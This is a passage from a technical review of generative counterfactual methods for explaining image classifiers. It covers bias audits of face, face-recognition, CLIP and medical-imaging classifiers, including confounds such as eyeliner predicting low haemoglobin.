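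The benefit of guided training varies much more. For faces it added less than one percentage point, which could be sampling noise with 1,000 images. A generator must draw hair, skin and glasses well to produce convincing faces, so even an unguided one has coordinates for much of what the face classifiers use. But an unguided generator can omit the small signs of disease on a leaf or a retina, and for the retina this left neither ranking able to flip a decision. Guidance also helped more with wild cats than with leaves, which *Explaining in Style* does not explain.

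The comparison leaves out a fourth arrangement, Wu's ranking on a guided generator. For the retina, guidance was necessary and AttFind succeeded with it, but a simpler ranking might have succeeded too.

Even with guidance, changing ten attributes flipped only a quarter of the cat-or-dog decisions, while changing 40 flipped 94%. Cats and dogs differ in so many visible ways that ten changes rarely outweigh the rest, so a low flip rate does not mean that the individual attributes are irrelevant.

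A high flip rate can also mislead, because changing many coordinates at once can spoil the image. In the second replication, van der Vleuten and colleagues also found that a few attributes are enough to flip decisions, but image quality, measured by FID, worsened as they changed more attributes together. Image damage may therefore cause some of the flips after ten edits. The replication's images were smaller and of lower quality than those in the original study, so its results don't show how many of the flips in the 2021 table have that cause.

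### Optimising a whole direction

AttFind tests coordinates one at a time, so it can miss an attribute that depends on many coordinates with small individual effects. Wu and colleagues, for instance, found no single coordinate for youth in the face generator they studied. A search for a direction in latent space can change many coordinates together, but the direction it finds may mix several attributes. *Explaining in Style* gives the example of GANalyze, an earlier method that changed every relevant attribute of a big cat at once when applied to a lion-or-cheetah classifier.

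Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, represent the unknown attribute by a hyperplane in latent space, as InterFaceGAN does for known ones. Without labels to fit the hyperplane, they adjust it until moving along its normal $w_b$ changes the classifier's output as much as possible. They generate $N$ images along this line, record the classifier's probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ and minimise

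$$\mathcal{L}_V = -\log\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}|p_{i+1}-p_i|\right)$$

The loss is low when the classifier assigns very different probabilities to neighbouring images. Gradient descent changes only the hyperplane, while the generator and the classifier stay fixed.

Rises and falls both count, so the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 differ by 0.27 per step on average, whereas a steady climb from 0.2 to 0.6 over the same number of steps averages 0.13. The search can therefore find an attribute like exposure, which AttFind might discard because both extremes raise the score. But it also favours directions along which the score changes erratically.

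Left to itself, this search would probably return the attribute that the classifier is supposed to predict. A gender classifier responds strongly when a face changes from male to female, and this is no discovery. Li and Xu therefore add a penalty for overlap with the direction of the target attribute, $w_t$, and with the directions of any attributes $K$ the auditor already knows about:

$$\mathcal{L}_\perp = |w_b^\top w_t| + \sum_{k \in K}|w_b^\top w_k|$$

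Li and Xu's printed formula omits the absolute values, but without them the penalty would favor a direction exactly opposite to $w_t$, which changes the same attribute in reverse. An auditor can also use the penalty to search for attributes a classifier relies on beyond those already known. When Li and Xu listed age, glasses, pose and smile as known, their search on gender classifiers found lighting and baldness.

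For positive controls, they trained classifiers on skewed data. One set of drawings contained more large hearts than small squares, so that a shape classifier would learn to rely on size. Across 480 combinations of attributes and generators, they compared the direction they found with the direction of the attribute they had used to skew the data. The average absolute cosine was 0.23 on one dataset and 0.17 on the other, where 1 is a perfect match. If those latent spaces had ten dimensions, a common size for such generators, a random direction would average about 0.26. The penalty kept the results away from the target attribute, but these averages give little reason to think that the search usually finds the attribute used to skew the data.

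The results for faces are better than chance. In W, which has 512 dimensions, a random direction would average about 0.035, and the search reached 0.06 on CelebA and 0.17 on FFHQ. Even 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees from the reference direction. But a classifier may depend on several attributes, so the search can find a real one that differs from the reference. The reference directions for faces were also estimates, because nobody knew the true biases of those classifiers.

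Li and Xu also applied the search to object and scene classifiers. They found that the "cat" probability varied with the shade of the fur, the "tower" probability with whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower, and the "bedroom" probability with the number of beds, which an auditor might not have thought to test. As with AttFind, people had to name these attributes by looking at the images.

### Optimising a path of realistic images

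Gradient-based searches can produce adversarial images even when every image comes from a generator. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared five such methods on animal photographs. They flipped between 92% and 98% of decisions, but the quality of the results differed greatly. REVISE, which minimises a mixture of pixel distance and classification loss, had the highest flip rate, 98%. It also had the worst score, 50.1, on a version of FID (lower is better) designed to be less easily fooled by adversarial changes. The paper's new method flipped 95% and scored 9.1.

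The new method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, optimises a path of latent vectors $z_0, \dots, z_T$, which begins at the encoded photograph. It measures each step by how much the image changes in the features $h_k$ of a robust network, one trained to resist adversarial examples. The whole path has the energy

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\lVert h_k(G(z_{i+1})) - h_k(G(z_i))\rVert_2^2$$

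where $w_k$ balances the layers of the robust network and $\delta t = 1/T$. Squaring makes one large jump more costly than several small steps, so a low-energy path changes the picture gradually.

To explain why a classifier labels a photograph "cat", the method starts with a path from that photograph to a picture of a dog. It first lowers the path's energy with both ends fixed. It then frees the dog end and adds a classification loss, whose weight increases during the optimisation. From time to time, it picks out the images on the path that the classifier labels "dog" and makes the one closest to the original photograph the new end.

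Some of the evaluation favours the method's assumptions. Zaher and colleagues shaped the path with one network and measured distances with another, which avoids testing the method on the exact features it optimised. But both networks were trained to resist adversarial examples, and the other methods did not optimise for robust features.

Zaher and colleagues did not test StylEx. They describe it as an exhaustive technique that ignores the geometry of realistic images, and AttFind does move each coordinate in a straight line by a fixed amount, wherever the image starts. But AttFind can choose among only about 12,000 single edits per image, which presumably gives it fewer ways to produce an adversarial image than an optimiser that can change every latent number at once. AttFind's output is also easier to interpret than a path from cat to dog. The last image on such a path may have a different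 muzzle, ears and fur, and the path does not show how much each change contributed to the decision.

### How diffusion and flow methods differ

Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise step by step, and flow-matching models learn a velocity that carries noise towards an image. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained diffusion model to explain a classifier's decisions, and *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained flow model. Both add some noise to a photograph, or to a compressed version of it, then restore it while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards another class. Neither needs a generator trained for each classifier, which is a considerable advantage over StylEx. In tests on celebrity faces, CLEAR flipped 99.6% of smile decisions and 100% of age decisions, and ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME.

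*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a flow to replace the information about the predicted class in a latent vector with information about another class. The method does not need gradients from the classifier, so it can also explain the decisions of human annotators.

Most of these methods return one edited image for each photograph and target class. Rerunning a diffusion model with different noise can give another version, but not a ranked list of the changes that affected the classifier's score. If the edited face is smiling, for example, the teeth, cheeks and eyes may all have changed. To get a list like AttFind's, an auditor would have to compare many pairs of images, find changes that recur and test each one separately.

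MaskDiME and CLEAR also limit where an edit can occur. For a smile, both start from the 5% of pixels that a gradient map or Grad-CAM marks as most relevant, and CLEAR then keeps only the largest connected region and a margin around it. This protects the rest of the face, but it would prevent an edit from changing the exposure of a whole X-ray, even if the classifier relied on exposure.

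## Audits of face-analysis classifiers

Face classifiers learn from photographs in which expression, age and gender are correlated with hair, makeup and other features. By editing these properties separately, auditors have found classifiers that use cues that should not matter, such as a smile detector that responds to makeup. They have also reopened the question of why gender classifiers make more errors on women with dark skin.

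### A smile detector that responds to makeup

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues published the first version of their work on smile detection as *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation* (2019). They counted how often each edit changed the classifier's decision. The classifier, a convolutional network trained on CelebA, was right about 89% of the time on real photographs.

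| Edit | "Smiling" became "not smiling" | "Not smiling" became "smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Make younger | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Add stubble | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Add a goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Remove the beard | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Add heavy makeup | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Add lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% |

Each percentage is a share of the faces that started with that decision, so the two columns are shares of different groups. Adding facial hair mostly changed decisions from "smiling" to "not smiling", and adding makeup did the opposite. The classifier's score changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit.

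The edit for high cheekbones visibly changed the mouth, so Denton and colleagues drew no conclusion about bias from it. Their examples of edits that kept the expression constant include youth, blond hair, stubble and heavy makeup, but not lipstick. The lipstick edit had the largest effect in the table, but it also redraws the mouth, which a smile detector should use. Some of those flips may therefore be a reasonable response to a change in the mouth's shape.

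The classifier's mistakes on real photographs are consistent with the results of the edits. Among people who were not smiling, it reported a smile on 17.5% of those with lipstick and 12.1% of those without. Among people who were smiling, it missed the smile on 4.2% of those with lipstick and 11.3% of those without. The pattern was reversed for beards. Each kind of evidence is weak alone, since people who wear lipstick differ from others in many ways, and an edit may change more than the attribute it is named for. Together they make it fairly likely that the classifier relied on gendered cues. The photographs are less informative about age. The classifier made both kinds of mistake less often on faces labelled young, which doesn't fit a simple tendency to report fewer smiles on young faces.

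CelebA also labels each face as male or not, and the classifier missed 11.2% of the smiles on faces with the "Male" label but 5.0% on the rest. Denton and colleagues published these error rates but chose not to edit faces along a "Male" direction. The label is binary, and they could not tell whether it was meant to record sex or gender. The celebrities in the photographs also show a narrow range of gender expression. An edit based on the label would therefore change whichever features distinguish the two groups in this dataset, and publishing the results might seem to endorse the view that men and women do and should look that way. Denton and colleagues recommend editing only characteristics that are mostly objective, such as a beard.

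This decision did not limit the audit much, because the edits to facial hair and makeup still revealed much of the gendered pattern. It also did not remove gender from the edits entirely, since the makeup direction sometimes added or removed a beard.

### Gender classifiers on portraits and on matched faces

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of parliament from African and Nordic countries. They chose the portraits to balance gender and skin colour. The worst one misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while none of the classifiers misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. According to Balakrishnan and colleagues, Buolamwini and Gebru conjectured that the algorithms themselves performed differently when only gender and skin colour changed.

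To test this, Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers with the same standard architecture, one on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a collection designed to be better balanced by race, gender and age. On the researchers' own copy of the parliamentary portraits, both classifiers did significantly worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had.

The portraits cannot show whether skin colour caused these errors. Almost none of the light-skinned women have short hair, and few of the men have long hair. If a classifier tends to mistake short-haired women for men, most of the women it misclassifies will be dark-skinned. An analyst would normally compare women with the same hair length, but the portraits include too few light-skinned women with short hair for a reliable comparison.

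Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore used transects, the grids of matched synthetic faces. In the 5,335 images of adults they kept, hair length was much less correlated with skin colour than in the real photographs, but makeup and beards were still strongly correlated with gender.

The classifiers again made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. When Balakrishnan and colleagues compared faces of the same gender and hair length, neither classifier's error rate differed consistently between light and dark skin. Hair length made almost no difference for men. The researchers suspect this was partly because the generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which gave the classifiers a second cue.

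The regression on all the rated attributes gave similar results. Balakrishnan and colleagues list the coefficients for facial hair first, followed by gender, hair length and makeup, then several levels of age and expression, and finally dark and light skin. They plot the coefficients on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where a difference of 1 between the coefficients for two levels of an attribute multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.7. The skin-colour coefficients were close to zero for both classifiers.

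The study's results therefore match those from the portraits on gender but not on skin colour, and they add hair length, age and facial hair as sources of error. Both classifiers tended to do best on young and middle-aged adults. The one trained on CelebA often labelled small boys and babies as female.

Part of the gap between women and men may come from the decision threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, most errors were on women, but a threshold of 0.8 minimised total errors. A developer can change the threshold without retraining the network, whereas correcting a reliance on hair length would require different training images or a different training method.

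### Two meanings of a difference in error rates

The portraits and the transects measure different quantities. An error gap compares the people in a population as they are, with whatever hair, age and makeup they have. The effect of skin colour is how much the error rate would change if skin colour changed and everything else stayed the same. Let $e(g,h)$ be the error rate for women with skin colour $g$ and hair length $h$, and let $P(h \mid g)$ be the share of women with skin colour $g$ who have hair length $h$. The gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women is then

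$$\sum_h P(h \mid \text{dark})\,[e(\text{dark},h)-e(\text{light},h)] + \sum_h [P(h \mid \text{dark})-P(h \mid \text{light})]\,e(\text{light},h)$$

The first sum is the difference that skin colour makes among women with the same hair length. The second comes from the groups having different mixes of hair length.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 30% of women with short hair and 5% of women with long hair, whatever their skin colour. If 80% of the dark-skinned women in a test set have short hair, but only 10% of the light-skinned women do, the error rates are 25% for dark-skinned women and 7.5% for light-skinned women. The gap is 17.5 percentage points, although the first sum is zero.

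Even if the first sum is zero and hair explains the errors, the classifier would still misclassify dark-skinned women in this test set more than three times as often. The transect study doesn't contradict the similar gap measured in *Gender Shades*, but it is evidence against skin colour itself causing the errors, at least in the two classifiers tested. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test the commercial systems because companies can change them without notice, and other researchers could not then repeat the experiment. The classifiers they did test had a similar pattern of errors, but the commercial systems' errors may have a different cause.

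American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could predict both from estimates of each attribute's effect. To predict disparate impact, the auditor would also need to know how often each combination of attributes occurs among the people the classifier will be used on.

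The two measurements also suggest different changes to the training set. Someone who saw only the portraits might add more dark-skinned women. The transects suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, as well as more children, teenagers and perhaps older people. Adding dark-skinned women might also help, because many of them would probably have short hair.

Balakrishnan and colleagues describe their measurements as properties of the algorithm that hold for any population. This is true of the classifier's response to a single image, but an average effect depends on which faces are averaged. Hair length mattered for women and hardly at all for men, so its average effect would be smaller in a set with more men.

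### Cues that the ratings missed

The generator tended to give dark-skinned women earrings, which were not rated. This makes the finding that skin colour had almost no effect less certain than the other findings. If dark skin raised the error rate by five percentage points and the earrings, as a cue to gender, lowered it by five, the measured difference would be zero. Balakrishnan and colleagues raise this problem but do not estimate its size.

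Other unrated features could matter too, and StylEx gives some idea of what they might be because it does not start from a list of attributes. For a classifier of perceived gender, *Explaining in Style* lists, in order, stubble, moustache, lipstick, eyebrow thickness, nose width, eye makeup, a fringe and raised eyebrows. Facial hair and makeup also ranked high in the transect study, even though that study measured errors and StylEx measures changes in the classifier's score. This agreement is some reason to believe that gender classifiers commonly use these cues.

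Nobody rated nose width or eyebrows in the transect study. If a classifier treats a wide nose as masculine, for example, it will probably make more errors on women from populations where wide noses are common. Editing skin colour alone would not reveal these errors, and if the edit also changed nose width, the auditor might attribute them to skin colour.

For perceived age, the listed attributes include skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, hair colour, the thickness and position of the lips, a fringe, eye makeup, and white or dark facial hair. White hair is a sensible cue to age, whereas glasses and eye makeup are likely to mislead the classifier about many people. The label "skin pigmentation" could refer to age spots or to overall skin colour, which would have very different implications for fairness.

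### Face recognition

A face-recognition system returns a similarity score for two pictures, and its operator sets the minimum score that counts as a match. The system can reject two pictures of the same person, which is a false non-match, or accept pictures of two different people, which is a false match. Lowering this threshold reduces false non-matches but increases false matches.

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, adapted the matched-face approach to this task. They used EG3D, a GAN that models the face in three dimensions, which gives precise control over pose. From each of 100 random starting points, they made six faces, intended to look like a White man and woman, a Black man and woman, and an East Asian man and woman. They then made four new versions of each of the 600 faces for each of pose, lighting, age and expression.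 Including the original, this gave 17 images per face and 10,200 in total.

There is no record of whether two synthetic images show the same person, so Liang and colleagues asked people to judge. They formed 12,000 pairs intended to show one person and 36,000 pairs intended to show two people of the same race and gender. Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers discarded the two highest and two lowest ratings, averaged the other five and counted the pair as the same person if the average fell below a cutoff. Two other cutoffs gave broadly the same results. The project collected 555,000 ratings in total, including 123,000 of single images.

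They tested three public research models, each trained on a different collection of real faces: VGGFace2, MS1MV3 or Glint360k.

| What differed within a pair | Results by group |
|---|---|
| Pose | All three models showed significant differences by race, and the Glint360k model did much worse on Black women |
| Lighting | Accuracy was fairly even, but the MS1MV3 model did worse on Black and East Asian women |
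| Expression | All three models did best on White men |
| Age | All three models did worst on Black men, and the VGGFace2 model did better on White faces |

Overall, the models made the fewest errors on White men and women. Differences between men and women were less consistent. At a single threshold, the rates of false matches and false non-matches also differed between groups, so an operator who sets the threshold using one group may get unexpected results with another.

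These results do not conflict with the gender study's finding about skin colour, because the tasks and the edits differ. Liang and colleagues changed the apparent race of the whole face, which can alter the shape of the eyes, nose and mouth as well as skin colour. Their result therefore does not show which of these changes made recognition harder.

The generator might also have caused some of the difference. If it drew Black and East Asian faces with less variety, a recognition system would confuse them more often even if it were equally accurate on real faces from every group. Liang and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing starting points that gave varied face shapes. They also found no statistical difference between groups in how similar human judges rated the pairs. However, people tend to be better at telling apart faces from their own demographic group, and the researchers could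 not ensure that their judges came from different parts of the world. Judges who were less sensitive to differences among Black faces might not have noticed a lack of variety.

### Vision-language models

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) later used 18,000 of these synthetic faces to study CLIP, a model that learned from images and text together and does not need a fixed set of categories. They named the collection CausalFace in their paper, *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*. They measured how closely each face matched captions such as "a photo of a friendly person", using adjectives that social psychologists have validated for describing how people judge one another.

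For a face with CLIP vector $i$, an adjective caption with vector $t_a$ and a neutral caption with vector $t_0$, the score is

$$\Delta = \cos(i,t_a)-\cos(i,t_0)$$

The subtraction is needed because CLIP does not match even the neutral caption equally to all groups. "A photo of a person" matched the faces of Asian women more closely than those of other groups, and the faces of Black men less closely.

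When Black women frowned, their faces had the lowest scores of any group on seven of eight social dimensions, including competence. When they smiled broadly, they had the highest competence score of any group. Because the seven dimensions include undesirable traits such as dishonesty, a low score is not always unfavourable. The results are better evidence that CLIP responds unusually strongly to Black women's expressions than that it always scores them unfavourably. Competence scores also fell with age for Black and White women, most steeply for Black women, but stayed roughly constant for men.

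Expression changed CLIP's scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Lighting mostly raised or lowered the scores for favourable and unfavourable traits together (correlation 0.93). Hausladen and colleagues conclude that lighting affects how easily CLIP can read a face rather than which traits CLIP associates with the person. An auditor who ignored lighting could therefore mistake a difference in the photography for a difference between groups.

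When Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on real photographs, 38,744 from FairFace and 14,630 from UTKFace, the groups overlapped much more and the age pattern for Black women was no longer apparent. They attribute this to noise from the photographs' uncontrolled expressions, lighting and poses. Matching the faces revealed a difference here that ordinary photographs did not show, whereas in the gender study it had removed an apparent effect of skin colour.

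That is plausible, but the pattern might also be peculiar to these synthetic faces. They come from only 100 starting points, and the same invented people appear at every age, which makes the curves smoother. The generator may also age Black women unrealistically. Standard summary measures of bias were similar for the synthetic and real collections, which is reassuring about the images in general but doesn't verify this pattern. The team also found small differences in brightness between groups and tested only one version of CLIP. Repeating the study with faces from an unrelated generator would help, especially since Pietro Perona of the California Institute of Technology co-wrote the gender, face-recognition and CLIP studies.

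*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edits photographs of real people to change only the face, then compares the answers of five vision-language models. Demographic differences persisted throughout the tests, but their size and direction varied substantially with the task and scenario. The edits sometimes also altered apparent age, expression, hair or the neckline. The paper therefore emphasises patterns that recur across occupations and models, and does not treat the results as estimates of bias in the general population.

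Models newer than the classifiers of 2018 to 2020 therefore still show bias by apparent race and gender. However, neither study of vision-language models tested whether current models still misjudge the gender of short-haired women.

### Generators trained on skewed collections

A generator used to measure a classifier's bias may itself be biased. The StyleGAN2 model in the gender study was trained on FFHQ, and most of its random faces looked White. Balakrishnan and colleagues reply that they used human ratings to find the parts of latent space that produce darker skin, rather than testing on random faces, and collected further ratings of how each face looked. If someone notices an unwanted link, such as the one between dark-skinned women and earrings, the team can collect ratings for it, adjust the analysis and correct the edits.

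This answers the objection for links that people notice. It cannot supply faces that the generator cannot produce, and Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no tool for estimating which faces were missing. Ratings also cannot rule out faint artefacts that people cannot see but that affect a classifier.

Removing bad images can itself introduce bias. Liang and colleagues discarded faces that raters found unnatural, and one of the main types was men with hairstyles typical of women. Some of these images may have been poorly generated, but raters may also have judged some to be fake because the men looked unusual. In the gender study, the researchers also removed every face whose gender the raters found ambiguous. An audit built this way provides little evidence about people whose appearance does not fit the usual expectations, although a gender classifier is particularly likely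 to misclassify them.

### Perceived gender and a person's own gender

These audits treat raters' perceptions of a synthetic face as the correct labels, because the face doesn't belong to anyone and so has no true gender, age or race. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare this to the way people see the *Venus de Milo* as female and Michelangelo's *David* as male, although both are marble. They argue that a face classifier, too, can only predict how an onlooker would describe someone, because a photograph gives no direct access to the person's identity.

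Comparing a classifier's answers with raters' labels is a reasonable way to test whether it agrees with people, and the raters in the transect study were fairly consistent with one another. But their agreement does not show that they are right about real people. If the raters and the classifier both take a short-haired woman for a man, the classifier's answer counts as correct, so the study may underestimate how much hair length matters. It also cannot measure how often a classifier contradicts people's own accounts of their gender, which is the error that matters most to someone misgendered by a system. To measure that, researchers would need photographs of real people who had stated their gender and agreed to take part.

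### Editing race and gender

Some critics object to treating race or gender as something an experimenter can change while holding the rest of a person fixed. Denton and colleagues cite the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann among those who argue that this misunderstands how race works in society. On this view, an experimenter couldn't make a person Black and leave the rest of them unchanged, because race also shapes how other people treat and interpret everything else about that person. The experiment would then have no clear meaning, however realistic its images were.

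Denton and colleagues limit their claims to the effects of editing observable features such as beards and makeup, which may be strongly correlated with gender but do not constitute it. An auditor can interpret a classifier's response to a beard without a theory of gender.

Balakrishnan and colleagues follow this approach for skin colour, which raters judged on a six-point scale used in dermatology, but they also edit gender as a whole. Liang and colleagues edit both race and gender, using directions fitted to an existing classifier's labels. If those labels reflect a stereotype of how Black women look, the edited faces may reproduce it. The team had a person check that the faces matched the intended groups, but this would not remove a stereotype that the person also held.

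An auditor who refuses to make any face-wide edits could also miss discrimination based on people's overall appearance. A system may respond to a combination of features even if it barely responds to any one of them, so changing only skin colour, then only hair, then only makeup might not reveal the response. An auditor can use face-wide edits to detect it, as long as they describe the result as a response to faces that look a certain way to certain raters, and not as the effect of race or gender itself.

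## Attributes found in retinal, eye and chest images

*Explaining in Style* reported the first medical test of StylEx, using a classifier that detects diabetic macular oedema in photographs of the retina. The highest-ranked attributes matched known signs of disease. This result serves as a positive control because ophthalmologists already know what the condition looks like, and the search found the right signs without anyone listing them. It is weaker evidence of how the search performs when nobody knows what the classifier relies on.

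Lang and colleagues then examined classifiers of that second kind. Some of them predict things that doctors do not normally read from the images, such as a person's sex from a retinal photograph or race from a chest X-ray.

### Eight classifiers and their data

In the published version of the study, from April 2024, the researchers trained a classifier, trained a StylEx generator to preserve the classifier's output, searched for the style coordinates that changed that output most, and showed the edited images to a panel of experts. They did this for eight tasks, using photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina (fundus photographs) and chest X-rays.

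| Image | What the classifier predicts | AUC (%) | Attributes that passed the filter | Attributes the panel discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 87.3 | 4 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | Poor blood-sugar control (HbA1c of 9% or more) | 70.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin (below 11 g/dL) | 79.1 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 93.9 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoking | 70.8 | 3 | 1 |
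| Retina | Systolic blood pressure above 140 | 77.8 | 4 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 96.9 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Black race, as patients reported it | 96.1 | 9 | 3 |

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Lang and colleagues aimed for an AUC of about 80%. Four of the eight classifiers fall short of this, although the confidence interval for haemoglobin, 77.6 to 80.7, just includes 80%.

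The source of the images affected several findings. The 151,267 eye photographs came from a Los Angeles County programme that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The county's clinics mainly serve people who are uninsured or have low incomes. The retinal photographs came from UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers who joined between the ages of 40 and 69, about 92% of them White. For chest abnormalities, the team combined X-rays from five hospital centres in India with a public American collection. For the work on race, it used 162,639 X-rays of critical-care patients at one Boston hospital.

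### How the panel worked

The panel for eye and retinal images had eight members: two ophthalmologists, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists with backgrounds in social and health-services research, a specialist in human–computer interaction, and a scientist who had worked across several medical fields. For chest X-rays, a radiologist with 18 years of experience replaced the two ophthalmologists.

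According to the supplement to Lang and colleagues' preprint, the panel members first practised on a cat-or-dog classifier, including some changes that were hard to interpret. They then saw the medical attributes one at a time, each in five animated images that switched between less and more of the attribute, with the classifier's prediction alongside. The clinicians wrote down what they thought was changing, and the social scientists read those notes and added their interpretations. Everyone then reviewed all the notes and searched the literature before a joint discussion. The panel did not have to agree, and where several explanations were plausible it recorded them all.

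Written prompts covered possible causes at several levels, from biology and income to the layout of hospital rooms and how staff use the camera. The team later described the procedure in *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024). According to a project summary by Lang and colleagues, the procedure sorts associations into four groups: known ones, ones in the clinical literature that would benefit from more statistical work, new ones that deserve investigation, and ones that probably reflect confounding or another bias.

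The panel had time to discuss only 15 of the 42 attributes that passed the automatic filter. An expert chose changes that were easy to see, did not repeat one another and seemed physiologically realistic. Selecting for realism is a problem for an audit, because an attribute that makes no physiological sense may be a shortcut. Eyeliner was among the 15, but the expert may have left out other shortcuts. The proportion of medically sensible attributes among the 15 is therefore a poor estimate of how much the classifiers rely on such attributes.

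Reviewers who know what a classifier predicts may also read that condition into an ambiguous change. A later study, *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), kept this information from its reviewer, an ophthalmologist. She examined 19 internal features of RETFound, a general-purpose model for retinal images. The researchers had chosen the features because they helped predict glaucoma, cataract, myopia, macular degeneration or age, but she saw only a neutral code for each feature and the six images that activated it most. She judged 13 clinically meaningful. Of the six she rejected, automatic labelling had separately flagged four as features of the image border or image quality. The study used real images instead of edited ones, so its numbers can't be compared with the panel's, but the same blinding would be easy to add to a review of StylEx attributes.

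### Signs that doctors already knew

Both cataract attributes are familiar to ophthalmologists. The predicted probability of cataract rose when the generator added cortical spokes, which are cloudy streaks running from the edge of the lens towards its centre. It also rose when the generator dimmed the red reflex, the reddish glow of light returning from the retina. One of the two attributes for low haemoglobin was fading of the blood vessels in the conjunctiva, the membrane that covers the white of the eye. Doctors have long used a pale conjunctiva as a sign of anaemia.

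In retinal images, narrower arterioles (small arteries) raised the predicted probability of high blood pressure, and wider veins raised the predicted probability of smoking. In chest X-rays, the predicted probability of an abnormality rose when the left ventricle was enlarged, the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) was wider, or the aortic knob (the visible curve of the aorta above the heart) was more prominent.

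The vessel findings are more informative than the cataract ones because nobody had looked at the retinal vessels to produce the labels. The blood-pressure labels came from a measurement on the arm, and the smoking labels came from the volunteers' own answers. The cataract classifier learned from the notes of ophthalmologists who had reviewed the patients' photographs, so it unsurprisingly picked up the signs they look for.

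Even when a sign agrees with the literature, the reason it helps the classifier can remain unclear. Wide retinal veins are associated with both smoking and cardiovascular disease, and the panel doubted that anyone could find a group of smokers that would cleanly separate the two. A wide mediastinum is common in older people with hardened arteries, so the chest classifier may partly be responding to age. Lang and colleagues could not check this using predicted age because this classifier, unlike the others, had no extra outputs for possible confounders.

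The panel ruled out some alternative explanations by looking closely at the edits. A heart changes size as it beats, but the enlargement affected only one part of it. Poor patient positioning can make the mediastinum look wide, but it would normally make the heart look wider too, and the heart did not change in the edits that widened the mediastinum.

### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

The second attribute for low haemoglobin was eyeliner. The machine-learning researchers first described it as "eye makeup", and the panel narrowed this to the thickness and density of dark eyeliner on the upper lid. More eyeliner meant a higher predicted probability of low haemoglobin.

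When the generator thickened the eyeliner, the network's predicted probability that the patient was female rose too. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and women are more likely than men to wear eyeliner, so a classifier can use eyeliner to help predict low haemoglobin even if the two are unrelated among women or among men. In a hypothetical clinic with equal numbers of women and men, half of the women and 2% of the men wear eyeliner. If 12% of the women and 3% of the men have low haemoglobin, whether or not they wear eyeliner, then 11.7% of the people with eyeliner have low haemoglobin, compared with 6.0% of those without.

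The change in predicted sex would not prove confounding by itself. A pale conjunctiva might also raise the probability of "female" because anaemia is more common in women, even though it is a real sign of anaemia. With eyeliner, confounding is easy to recognise because everyone knows that anaemia does not cause people to wear makeup. If the attribute had been an unfamiliar change in the tissue of the eyelid, the panel would have seen the same two probabilities rise but had much less basis for telling confounding from a real sign.

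A better test is to look at women and men separately. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) scored retinal photographs of 1,653 people on the Japanese island of Kumejima from 0 (typically male) to 1 (typically female). Smokers averaged 0.39 and non-smokers 0.57, but 69.5% of the men smoked, compared with only 15.1% of the women. Among men, smokers averaged 0.34 and non-smokers 0.36, and among women the averages were 0.65 and 0.64. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the overall gap came from the larger share of men among the smokers.

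The panel proposed an equivalent test for eyeliner: running the haemoglobin classifier on groups that differ less in makeup use, such as patients of the same sex. It also asked whether the classifier would respond to metallic or light-coloured eyeliner, or to dark eyeliner on darker skin. Age may contribute as well, since older people also tend to have lower haemoglobin. Lang and colleagues conclude that anyone using such a model would first have to deal with the confounding. Clinics could ask patients to remove makeup before the photograph, but patients might not want to, and the classifier would lose a cue it had learned to use.

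### Exposure in chest X-rays

The third attribute of the abnormality classifier was exposure, but the study is inconsistent about the direction. The preprint's abstract links abnormality to underexposed images, and its discussion also refers to low exposure, but its results section and the panel's notes describe overexposed, darker images. The version that Lang and colleagues published in April 2024 has the same inconsistency.

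The darker direction is more likely to be correct. The results and the notes describe what people saw in the edited images, and greater exposure makes a conventional X-ray darker. The panel's explanation also depends on that direction. Both directions could be right only if very dark and very light images each raised the abnormality score. The automatic filter should have removed such an attribute, because the filter required opposite changes to have opposite effects.

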